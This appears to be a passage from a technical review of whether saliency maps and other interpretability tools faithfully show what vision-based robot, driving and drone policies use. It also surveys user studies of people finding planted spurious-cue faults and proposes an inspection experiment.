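In OpenVLA, the event-related features clearly mattered more than random ones. But intervening on features chosen for their role in one task harmed other tasks almost as much, so these features are probably shared across many tasks, even if their timing suggests a more specific role.

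Switching off features in the backbone of π0.5 had only a small effect, but this doesn't prove that the features are unused. If several features carry the same information, switching off one changes little, as with the car that needs only one of two lane markings. In the action expert, switching off almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from doing its task. The robot therefore depends on those features, but this result reveals little about what each one means.

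Gentler changes can alter how a robot does a task without making it fail. Jin and colleagues amplified two features in the action expert of π0.5 by 50%, each in a different task that involved lifting a bowl. The arm raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and all 50 trials succeeded. The feature that produced the 6.1 cm increase was one of the randomly chosen ones, which the search for event-related features had not selected. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, and that choosing a feature and a strength to produce a desired change is still an open problem.

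## Whether a picture shows what the policy uses

Some methods produce convincing heat maps even for networks that have learned nothing. When the gate is the brightest thing in a racing drone's heat map, an engineer is likely to conclude that the policy steers by the gate, and then that it will fly well wherever there is a gate. Both conclusions assume that the map depends on what the policy has learned, so that assumption is worth checking first.

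A heat map is faithful if it shows what drives the command, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Judging faithfulness takes an experiment, because nobody knows in advance what drives the command. If a bad policy steers by the clouds, a faithful map highlights the clouds, while an unfaithful one may well highlight the gate.

### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the output-layer weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers and redrew its heat maps. They then randomised the layers below, one block at a time, through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. A heat map that is useful for debugging should change substantially during this process.

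When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradient maps changed. Grad-CAM maps did too, though only a little by one measure of similarity. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, showing much the same bird even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, and its maps also stayed almost the same.

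In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

To show where such outlines come from, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional filter, which applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results to give an output c. The derivative for the pixel at (i, j) is

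∂c/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i − u, j − v) · w(u, v)

where w holds the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, a is the same everywhere, so all pixels get the same derivative. At the edge of an object the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the derivative changes with it. The outline therefore appears even if the weights are random. A racing gate has strong outlines, and an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network at all, would highlight it too.

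Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. An earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that its maps hardly changed. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this to how the study compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, like the baseline, so they score zero whatever the weights are. The comparison counted these zeros as agreement and ignored the signs of the scores. Without the black pixels, the correlation between the maps fell to about 0.4, and with the signs kept it fell to zero.

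Adebayo and colleagues' later paper also found no correlation once the signs of the scores were included. But viewers could still recognise the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the image. An engineer who uses it should at least show positive and negative scores in different colours.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a digit is the only thing in its image, so highlighting it may be correct for both a trained and a random network. They built a task with two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On this test, Guided Backpropagation did as well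 as the plain gradient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the randomization test gives noisy maps high scores. A method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get almost the best possible score, because two such maps have nothing in common. But a faithful map should keep some of its features when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of random layers above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map.

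Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions of each image that a method scored highest and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of their ranking on the randomisation test.

For policies, the evidence comes from video games. Rosynski and colleagues argue that the comparison with edge detectors doesn't apply to deep reinforcement learning. They compared well-trained and poorly trained agents rather than randomising any weights. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish, one agent had learned to stay at a fixed depth and fire at whatever came along. Its Guided Backpropagation map was strong around a fish at that depth and almost blank around the others, whereas an edge detector would have outlined them all.

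Maps from the same method also helped Rosynski and colleagues find two programming errors in an agent that was still scoring over 3,000 points. This is good evidence that the maps depended on these particular networks, though it doesn't refute the results for image classifiers.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) randomised the weights of agents that played four games. They tested methods that cover or blur parts of the image, using 1,000 frames from each game. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the output layer than simple black patches did. This is a reason to check methods that work by changing the image, even though they seem faithful by design.

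A randomisation test takes little compute and can rule out a method for a particular network, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Sometimes a method's formula is enough to rule it out without a test. VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional feature maps, so randomising every control layer after them would not change its map, even though the drone would crash.

### From a bright region to a cause

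Even a heat map that depends on the policy's weights can mislead people about how the policy uses the highlighted object. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 11 papers that used heat maps to explain game-playing agents. The papers made 46 claims, 40 of which tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested such claims with three types of heat map. They changed the state of the game and used the game to draw the new frame, which avoids the smudges and patches left by editing pixels.

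Atrey and colleagues first examined Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and a trained agent's heat map was bright at the tunnel. If the claim were true in general, the bright region should move with the tunnel. When they mirrored the bricks, and then the ball and paddle as well, the bright region did not follow the tunnel.

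This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but the original map may still be faithful. An agent that had learned to respond to gaps only where it usually made them could produce the same maps. The mistake would then be to say that the agent responds to "tunnels", because that word also covers gaps it had never learned to use.

In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues occasionally reset the score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed much the same pattern each time. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

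The map correctly showed that the score mattered, which is a useful warning because a displayed score is an obvious candidate for a spurious cue. But it didn't show which changes to the score would do the most harm.

The third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies in Amidar seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness for the five enemies were weak, with some positive and others negative. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were practically zero (between −0.06 and 0.04).

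Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to suggest hypotheses, which experiments then have to test. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers in the field still use heat maps mainly for exploration.

### A driving network with two explanations for its failures

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, built attention weights into a driving network at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The network's input is a map-like drawing of the road from above, with lanes, traffic lights and other road users in separate layers. Removing a car from this drawing is easy because the road underneath is already there, whereas removing one from a camera image means making up the piece of road it hid.

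Kim and Bansal wanted attention maps that pick out a few objects. Ordinary attention highlighted almost everything that might matter and made the planned path less accurate. Their design passes the attention-weighted features through a narrow bottleneck, which gave sparser maps and slightly better accuracy than the original network.

Some changes to the scene shifted the attention maps in sensible ways. When Kim and Bansal removed the cars ahead, attention moved from the cars to a stop sign. In another scene, attention moved from the traffic lights to the cars ahead when the lights changed from red to green. These examples show that the maps follow the scene, but testing whether they show what the policy uses also requires comparing the planned paths before and after each change.

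In the failed cases, the attention maps mostly did not highlight oncoming lanes at intersections, which a careful driver would check before turning. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the driving model failed to attend to the right things, which would be a safety problem, or the attention map failed to explain the model.

The design of the network makes the second explanation quite possible. The part that plans the path also receives the lane layout through a separate branch that bypasses the attention weights, so a lane can be dark in the attention map and still affect the path. An engineer could test this by adding a car to the oncoming lane. If the planned path changes, the network uses information from that lane.

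### Removing objects in tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on robot arms and cars measure actions as well as maps. *VLA-Trace* replaces parts of a robot arm's camera image with background and measures how often the arm still completes its task. For the π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT models, hiding the target object lowered average success the most, by 76 and 60 points respectively. For the original OpenVLA, hiding the target lowered success by 48 points, but hiding the robot itself lowered it by 69. Someone who approved all three policies because their maps highlighted the target would have missed this difference. Hiding the background also lowered success for every model.

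*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. A success rate can't reveal this fault, since no robot can pick up a missing bottle. The arm's movement does reveal it, because a policy guided by the sight of the bottle would have moved differently.

Some driving models produce a written explanation along with a planned path, and like a picture, the explanation may not reflect what the model used to plan the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes objects from road scenes and reruns three such models. The new explanations no longer mentioned the removed objects, so they did respond to the scene. In some cases, however, the planned path did not match the new explanation, and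 an inspector who checked only the text would have missed this.

### The right cue and the wrong flight

Even if a map is faithful and the policy steers by the gate, the policy may respond too strongly. Let θ be the angle between the drone's heading and the gate, and let the policy turn the drone by kθ towards the gate at each step. The angle remaining after each step is (1 − k)θ.

With k = 0.5, an error of 10° shrinks to 5°, 2.5° and 1.25°. With k = 2.5, it becomes −15°, 22.5°, −33.75° and 50.6°, so the drone swings further to each side until the gate leaves the view of an 80° camera on the fourth step. The gradients of the two policies are

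∂c/∂x_i = k · ∂θ/∂x_i

and they differ only by the factor k. A program that stretches each map to the same maximum brightness removes this factor, so the two maps are identical. Delay makes the problem worse. If the drone responds at once, it overshoots more and more only when k exceeds 2, but if each command is based on a view one step old, the limit falls to 1.

A policy can also detect something without having learned what to do about it. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rosynski and colleagues found that one agent's map highlighted the oxygen bar when it was empty, but the agent had never learned to surface. They also found no link between Grad-CAM maps and the agent's choice of action, such as a fish appearing brighter on the map when the submarine swam away from it.

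Comparing commands on recorded flights doesn't fill this gap. Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues (2022), in *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents*, trained several controllers for a simulated race. One used features from a network that predicts where human pilots look, and another used points tracked from frame to frame. On flight paths not used to train either one, the controller with tracked points came closer to the expert's throttle, roll, pitch and yaw commands. But it completed only 104 of 180 flights, compared with 130 for the controller with gaze features. Closer commands on recorded frames didn't lead to more completed flights here, so looking at the right object in those frames doesn't guarantee them either.

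The phrase "wherever there is a gate" also covers scenes for which no one has made a map. The agent in Breakout treated a tunnel differently after the tunnel moved across the screen, and a drone might treat a gate differently on the other side of a room.

### Training a policy to look in the right places

Some researchers train policies to attend to the things people consider important. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, a driving policy that uses three cameras and a transformer. For each training image, the simulator supplied a mask of the nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. Training penalised the difference between this mask and the attention weights of the transformer's last layer:

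L_att = Σ_j M_j · log(M_j / A_j)

Here M_j is the share of the mask that falls on image patch j, and A_j is the average attention that the patch receives. The penalty is zero when M_j and A_j match for every patch. Porres and colleagues added it, with a weight of 10, to the usual penalty for deviating from the expert's steering and acceleration. The masks are needed only during training.

| Training data | Routes completed, ordinary training | Routes completed, guided attention |
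|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours | 70% | 73% |

The 55-hour policies drove in a different, more complex town, so that row is not directly comparable with the others. Guided attention clearly helped most when data was scarce. With 55 hours, it only slightly raised the share of completed routes, but the car committed fewer infractions, and its overall driving score rose from 36 to 58. Masks with deliberate errors also worked, giving 71% with 14 hours of data.

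The guided version's maps also looked much better. Porres and colleagues could not get readable maps from ordinary CIL++ even when it drove perfectly, so an unreadable map is not a sign of bad driving. In one scene, both versions braked correctly for a pedestrian, but only the guided version's map made sense to a person.

A sensible map from the guided policy is weaker evidence than it would have been without the penalty. Suppose that after ordinary training, 90% of policies that use the pedestrian produce sensible maps, as do 30% of those that don't. A sensible map then triples the odds that a policy uses the pedestrian. If training with the penalty raises both figures to 95%, a sensible map leaves the odds unchanged.

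The network could well meet this target without relying on the pedestrian. The penalty applies to the last of four attention layers, and the earlier layers have already mixed information from across the three camera images, so the element at the pedestrian's position may also carry information about a shadow or the car in front. Porres and colleagues show that guided attention improves driving, but they report no test of how the command changes when the highlighted objects are removed.

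The improvement in driving is good evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the maps. A bad map could still be useful. If a guided policy's attention suddenly spreads over the sky on a new road, something about the scene is probably unfamiliar, and a test drive there would be sensible.

In the drone-racing study, the map is even less closely tied to the controller. Pfeiffer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 18 human pilots in a simulator and trained a network to predict from each image where a pilot would look. The predicted gaze mostly fell on the next gate, as the pilots' gaze did. A controller that used features from this network completed 88% of flights along paths it had trained on, compared with 61% for one that used raw images and 55% for one that used tracked points.

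The controller receives 475 numbers from the middle of the gaze network, not the gaze map, which later layers produce from the same information. Deleting those layers would not change how the drone flies. The map predicts where a pilot would look, but the experiment doesn't test which parts of the image drive the thrust.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of human gaze. The raw images contain 360,000 numbers per frame, so compression alone may account for some of the improvement, as Pfeiffer and colleagues recognise. All three controllers also received the drone's true orientation, its true velocity and a reference path. To separate the effect of gaze from that of compression, the researchers could train the same network to predict something unrelated to gaze and use its features for flight.

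Maps can be scored by their overlap with the objects a person considers relevant, but this score measures how plausible the maps look to that person, and the policy may or may not use those objects. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores maps this way on simulated control tasks with distracting video backgrounds. Its maps match the task-relevant pixels with a score of 0.908 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.862 for the next-best method.

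The evidence on whether plausible maps go with good policies is mixed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a study in which the attention of game-playing agents grew closer to human gaze as their performance improved during training. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) found the opposite pattern in robot arms. A policy without memory had maps that matched human intuition, while two policies that use past frames had maps that sometimes highlighted details people would consider trivial. Those two policies coped better with changed backgrounds. The paper illustrates this with only three examples from one task, but they are enough to show that a sensible map doesn't guarantee robustness.

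### Moving the gate

For a sound test, the engineer should first use the picture to write down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating what the map highlights, what the policy has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. For a racing drone, the engineer might write that the gate is bright on the map because the policy steers towards its centre, so if the gate moves half a metre to the right at a distance of 5 metres, the drone will turn about 6° further right and fly through it.

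Several changes to the scene help to separate the possible explanations.

| Change | If the policy steers by the gate | If it steers by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gate only | The drone follows the gate | The drone flies to the gate's old position |
| Move the background only | The path stays the same | The path shifts with the background |
| Remove the gate | The drone stops correcting towards its old position | The drone still flies there |
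| Move another object of similar size | The path stays the same | The path changes little |

To test whether a policy uses an object, moving the object is usually better than removing it. A race track without a gate may be unlike anything in the training data, so erratic flight there would be hard to interpret. Moving the gate can also change other things, such as its shadow. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than the experimenter intended. If two objects carry the same information, the engineer has to move both.

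The easiest measurement uses recorded frames. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with robot arms. They recorded a policy's inputs during a successful run, changed only the instruction, and recomputed the actions without carrying them out. They started each calculation with the same random numbers, so these could not cause a difference in the actions. For a drone, the engineer would change the gate's position in the images and subtract the original command from the new one. If the policy has memory, the engineer would need to make the same change in all the frames it remembers, so that they are consistent with the current image.

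Testers also need to check that the editing process doesn't itself change the policy's output. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocks certain connections inside a robot policy. With nothing blocked, the modified program gives exactly the same output as the original at the start of every episode. A drone tester can likewise run scenes through the editing software without changing them and confirm that the commands stay the same.

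The engineer must then test the policy in flight, because a command that changes in the right direction may still be too weak, too strong or too late. The engineer should record the drone's path and its distance from the gate's centre, as well as whether it got through. Kaufmann and colleagues' drone passed a test of this kind when it flew through gates that people moved by hand.

If the drone follows the gate in 20 out of 20 independent flights, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The result applies only to the kinds of positions, lighting and backgrounds in those flights. To support the claim that the drone will fly well wherever there is a gate, the engineer has to vary these conditions as widely as they will vary in use.

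## Whether people find faults by looking

Moving the gate tests a suspicion the engineer already has, but a check before release also has to find unsuspected faults. Advocates of heat maps hope that a person who looks at enough of them will notice when something is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this with volunteers.

The volunteers had different tasks, and being good at one doesn't imply being good at another. Some predicted what a network would output for a new image. Others were told that a network might be relying on a particular cue and had to confirm or rule it out. A few had to judge a network without any hint of what might be wrong with it, as an engineer does when deciding whether to release a drone. Luo and colleagues already knew what their three drone policies could do and were mostly confirming it.

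### Predicting the output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of an image-classifying network. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar ones with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would report a cat (or, in half of the cases, a horse) in the new one. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heat map of the new photograph.

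Participants with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

Participants did worst when the network was wrong. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. The figures for these mistakes, which matter most to an inspector, are both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases.

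The heat maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was using. Among people with heat maps, 83.9% of the features listed were parts of the animal or things close to it, such as legs or a saddle. Without heat maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background or the colours. A heat map can't highlight a property of the whole image, such as its contrast, so it may make people less likely to notice faults that involve such properties. A drone that flies badly in dim light could have a fault of this kind.

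### When heat maps help and when they harm

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people with heat maps to people without them. Heat maps helped in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies had mixed results.

Whether heat maps helped people depended most on the task. They often helped people judge a network, especially when its problem was tied to a particular part of the image. They also helped people learn to tell similar things apart, such as two kinds of leaf. They rarely helped when people had to classify images themselves, whether the images were easy or hard. They didn't help people understand why a network confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the network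 was right or wrong.

Heat maps made some experts perform worse. In one medical study, heat maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Experienced chess players chose worse moves with two of the three kinds of map they tried.

The most consistent benefits were in finding bugs and biases, the task closest to inspection. This is the best evidence in favour of visual inspection, but the studies behind it vary in quality. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. At least 61.8% tested laypeople, and 5.9% tested AI experts. Distorting the maps usually had little effect on how well people did, which suggests that people may not read the maps closely.

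The review also counts one study as a success, although the study's own conclusion was negative. That study is the most thorough test so far of whether people can find a fault they haven't been told about.

### Planting a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers with known faults. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified ten breeds of dog. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only, so a classifier could recognise that class by the added cue alone.

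To confirm that a network had taken the bait, they added the cue to new images and calculated a score:

S = P( f(x + a) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the cue, x + a is the same image with the cue added, f is the network's answer, and j is the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score is the probability that adding the cue switches the answer to j. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, while sound networks had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

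Adebayo and colleagues tried three types of explanation:

- Heat maps, made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept. The user supplies images that contain the concept, such as a tag. The program fits a linear classifier that separates their internal values from those of other images, and then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score.
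- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much giving each one more weight would change the network's error on a particular test image.

They assessed the heat maps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and far below 0.1 for two random ones. The table compares each network's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity should be high for a faulty network and low for a sound one, because the tag doesn't affect a sound network's answer.

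| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both faulty and sound networks. For dogs, the sound network's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. An inspector who rejected every network whose map highlighted the tag would have rejected many sound ones. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps of faulty networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35, so they mostly failed to highlight it.

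An inspector who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. This is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps were fairly similar (similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiments). The other methods' maps differed more, scoring between 0.32 and 0.42. But the maps of two sound networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and an inspector normally has only one network.

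TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It did not reveal the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell apart. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the network was faulty, but an inspector would see this only by choosing a tagged test image.

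### What the participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
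|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw only the predictions rated the faulty network 4, and people with heat maps rated it 3. Müller rightly counts this as a benefit, because the heat maps made people more doubtful about the faulty network but not about the sound one. But Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that a 3 is not a rejection. A release decision is yes or no, and the typical participant with a heat map would not have stopped this network.

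The warning didn't change the median ratings of participants given heat maps, who still gave the sound network a 4 and the faulty one a 3. Only participants who were given both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network.

### Approving too readily

In the cat and horse study, participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The first figure combines people who saw heat maps with people who didn't, so the gap reflects a general tendency to overestimate the system. Müller's review cites several studies in which heat maps made people agree with a network more often without making them more accurate. In one of them, well-placed maps led people to agree with the network both when it was right and when it was wrong.

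People also approve too readily when given other kinds of explanation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people written rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plans that obeyed them would lose. They got 45% right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Because they tended to approve the rules, they were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss.

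Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those who knew formal logic did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Presenting the rules as plain text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference. The participants knew that some of the rules would be faulty and earned money for each correct answer, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an engineer who has spent a year on a policy and hopes to release it.

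Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, can also cut a search short. Müller's review describes a study by Balayn and colleagues in which AI developers used heat maps to look for bugs. Some stopped looking after they found an apparent problem in a few examples. Developers who stop there can miss a second fault even if the first is real, and they may not know whether the first affects many images or only the few they saw.

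### Studies of agents, vehicles and robots

Almost all of this evidence comes from still images. Müller's review excluded studies of video, and very few studies test whether people can find a fault in a control policy.

The best example is still a video game experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added a row of pixels at the top of each frame. For one network, these pixels revealed the expert's next move, so it could do well without using the rest of the frame. For the other, the pixels were random. Both networks matched or beat human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

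They then showed 31 students videos of both networks playing Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them, and asked which network had the more robust strategy. Without heat maps, 11 students chose the sound network and 15 chose the faulty one. With heat maps, 18 chose the sound network and 8 chose the faulty one.

This is encouraging, because the fault was invisible in the network's behaviour and the heat maps revealed it to people with no special training. But the conditions were favourable. The cue was a row of bright dots unrelated to the game, and the students compared a faulty network with a sound one, whereas an inspector usually has a single policy. Even so, 13 students did not pick the sound network. The study also had no control group that watched the plain videos twice.

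In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants watched an agent play a strategy game. One group saw heat maps, one saw charts of the rewards the agent expected, one saw both and one saw neither. The agent's estimates of its future rewards were too pessimistic, a fault that nobody had planted and that arose from its training. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward charts. If the four groups were about the same size and the charts made no difference, this would happen about once in 256 times. The study was not designed to test this, but the result suggests that a chart of the right quantity can be more useful than a heat map.

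Other studies of agents set different tasks:

- In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people guessed a driving policy's next steering command from the camera view and a set of logical rules extracted from the network. They did better than chance.
- *ASQ-IT* (2023) gave 13 students a simulated driver that changed its behaviour after a certain event, and asked them to pick the event from a list of four. They knew that there was something to find.
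- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked 70 people to explain failures that had already happened.
- *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm fumbling with a bottle and measured how reliable they thought it was.
- *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested how well people learned to predict a robot's path in new surroundings.

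None of these studies tests whether an inspector would discover an unsuspected fault in a policy that steers by camera, and there seems to be no such study for drones. In robotics, people mostly judge what the robot does rather than pictures of its internal workings. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes four uses of human judges, all based on the robot's behaviour: comparing two runs, scoring one run step by step, taking over from a running policy, and checking whether a generated video has the same outcome as the real run.

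In the study closest to a vehicle inspection, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Beside each image was a copy with red ellipses over the people an AI system had supposedly detected, though Müller had placed the ellipses by hand. Müller told participants that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

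Participants took danger into account anyway. In the second experiment, their average rating was 38.3 out of 100 when the system missed a person on the tracks close to the train, and 80.1 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. Considering danger makes sense when judging whether the train is safe. But it makes the ratings a poor measure of how well the system detects people, because a detector that misses someone far from the tracks may later miss someone on them.

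In the first experiment, participants also praised the system for highlighting people who were too small for them to make out. Those highlights happened to be correct, but people who credit a system with detecting things they can't see will probably do the same when a heat map of a drone's view shows a bright patch on empty sky.

### From photographs to flight video

A flight policy is harder to inspect than an image classifier, partly because its mistakes are less obvious. Most people can see that "beagle" is the wrong label for a picture of a pug, but few can tell from one frame whether a drone should turn at 10 or 15 degrees per second. To spot a wrong command, inspectors would need to see the correct one, or at least what happened next.

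An inspector also has to choose which frames to study, because a one-minute flight at 50 Hz has 3,000, far too many to study them all. Suppose a policy relies on a floor marking that appears in 1% of frames. An inspector who studies 50 random frames has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it. Adebayo and colleagues advise making heat maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the output that the cue affects. For a drone, this means choosing the right moments and the right part of the command, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know the fault. Playing the heat maps as a video at normal speed would show every frame, but each for only a fiftieth of a second.

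Video also has an advantage over photographs because people can see the drone wobble, hesitate or cut a corner. Heat maps are therefore worth using only if they reveal faults that people would miss by watching the flight, and a study can't show that they do without a video-only group.

### An experiment with planted faults

The missing experiment would start with pairs of flight policies. In training, one policy of each pair would see a painted stripe on the floor that always leads to the next gate. The other would see the same stripes in random places, like the random pixels in the Breakout experiment. The researchers would then add stripes to recorded frames and measure how often a command component c changes by more than a set amount δ:

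S = P( |c(x + a) − c(x)| > δ )

This measure adapts Adebayo and colleagues' score to continuous commands. It should be high for the faulty policy and close to zero for the sound one. Both policies should succeed equally often on ordinary courses, so that inspectors can't identify the faulty one from its results.

Giving an agent a fault that doesn't show in its behaviour takes some trial and error. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes attempts to train a flawed Space Invaders agent that looked normal. An agent that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. The agent eventually chosen couldn't see its own ship, and it took 160 million training steps instead of 50 million.

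The experiment should include several kinds of fault. One is reliance on a stripe, which heat maps should show well because a stripe has a location in the image. Another is reliance on overall brightness, which has no location. A third is a fault in the policy's memory, such as turning after a fixed delay instead of when the gate comes into view. Each fault should appear in several separately trained policies, because a single network's heat map may be unusually clear or unclear.

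The inspectors should be engineers who work on such systems. They should not know which faults exist or how many policies have one, and neither should the staff who run the sessions. Chance would assign each inspector to one of three groups with equal time:

| Group | Material |
|---|---|
| Control | Flight video only |
| Heat maps | The same video with heat maps of the policy |
| Placebo | The same video with heat maps from a different policy |

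The placebo group would show whether any benefit comes from what the maps contain or from looking more carefully. For each policy, the inspector would decide whether to release it and write down the reason. A rejection should count as finding the planted fault only if the reason names that fault, since otherwise an inspector could score well by rejecting everything.

Such a study can be fairly small. Suppose 30% of the control group's judgements of faulty policies are discoveries, and heat maps raise this to 50%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 93 independent judgements of faulty policies per group. If each inspector judges four faulty policies and four sound ones, each group needs about 24 inspectors, or somewhat more because one person's judgements are not fully independent.

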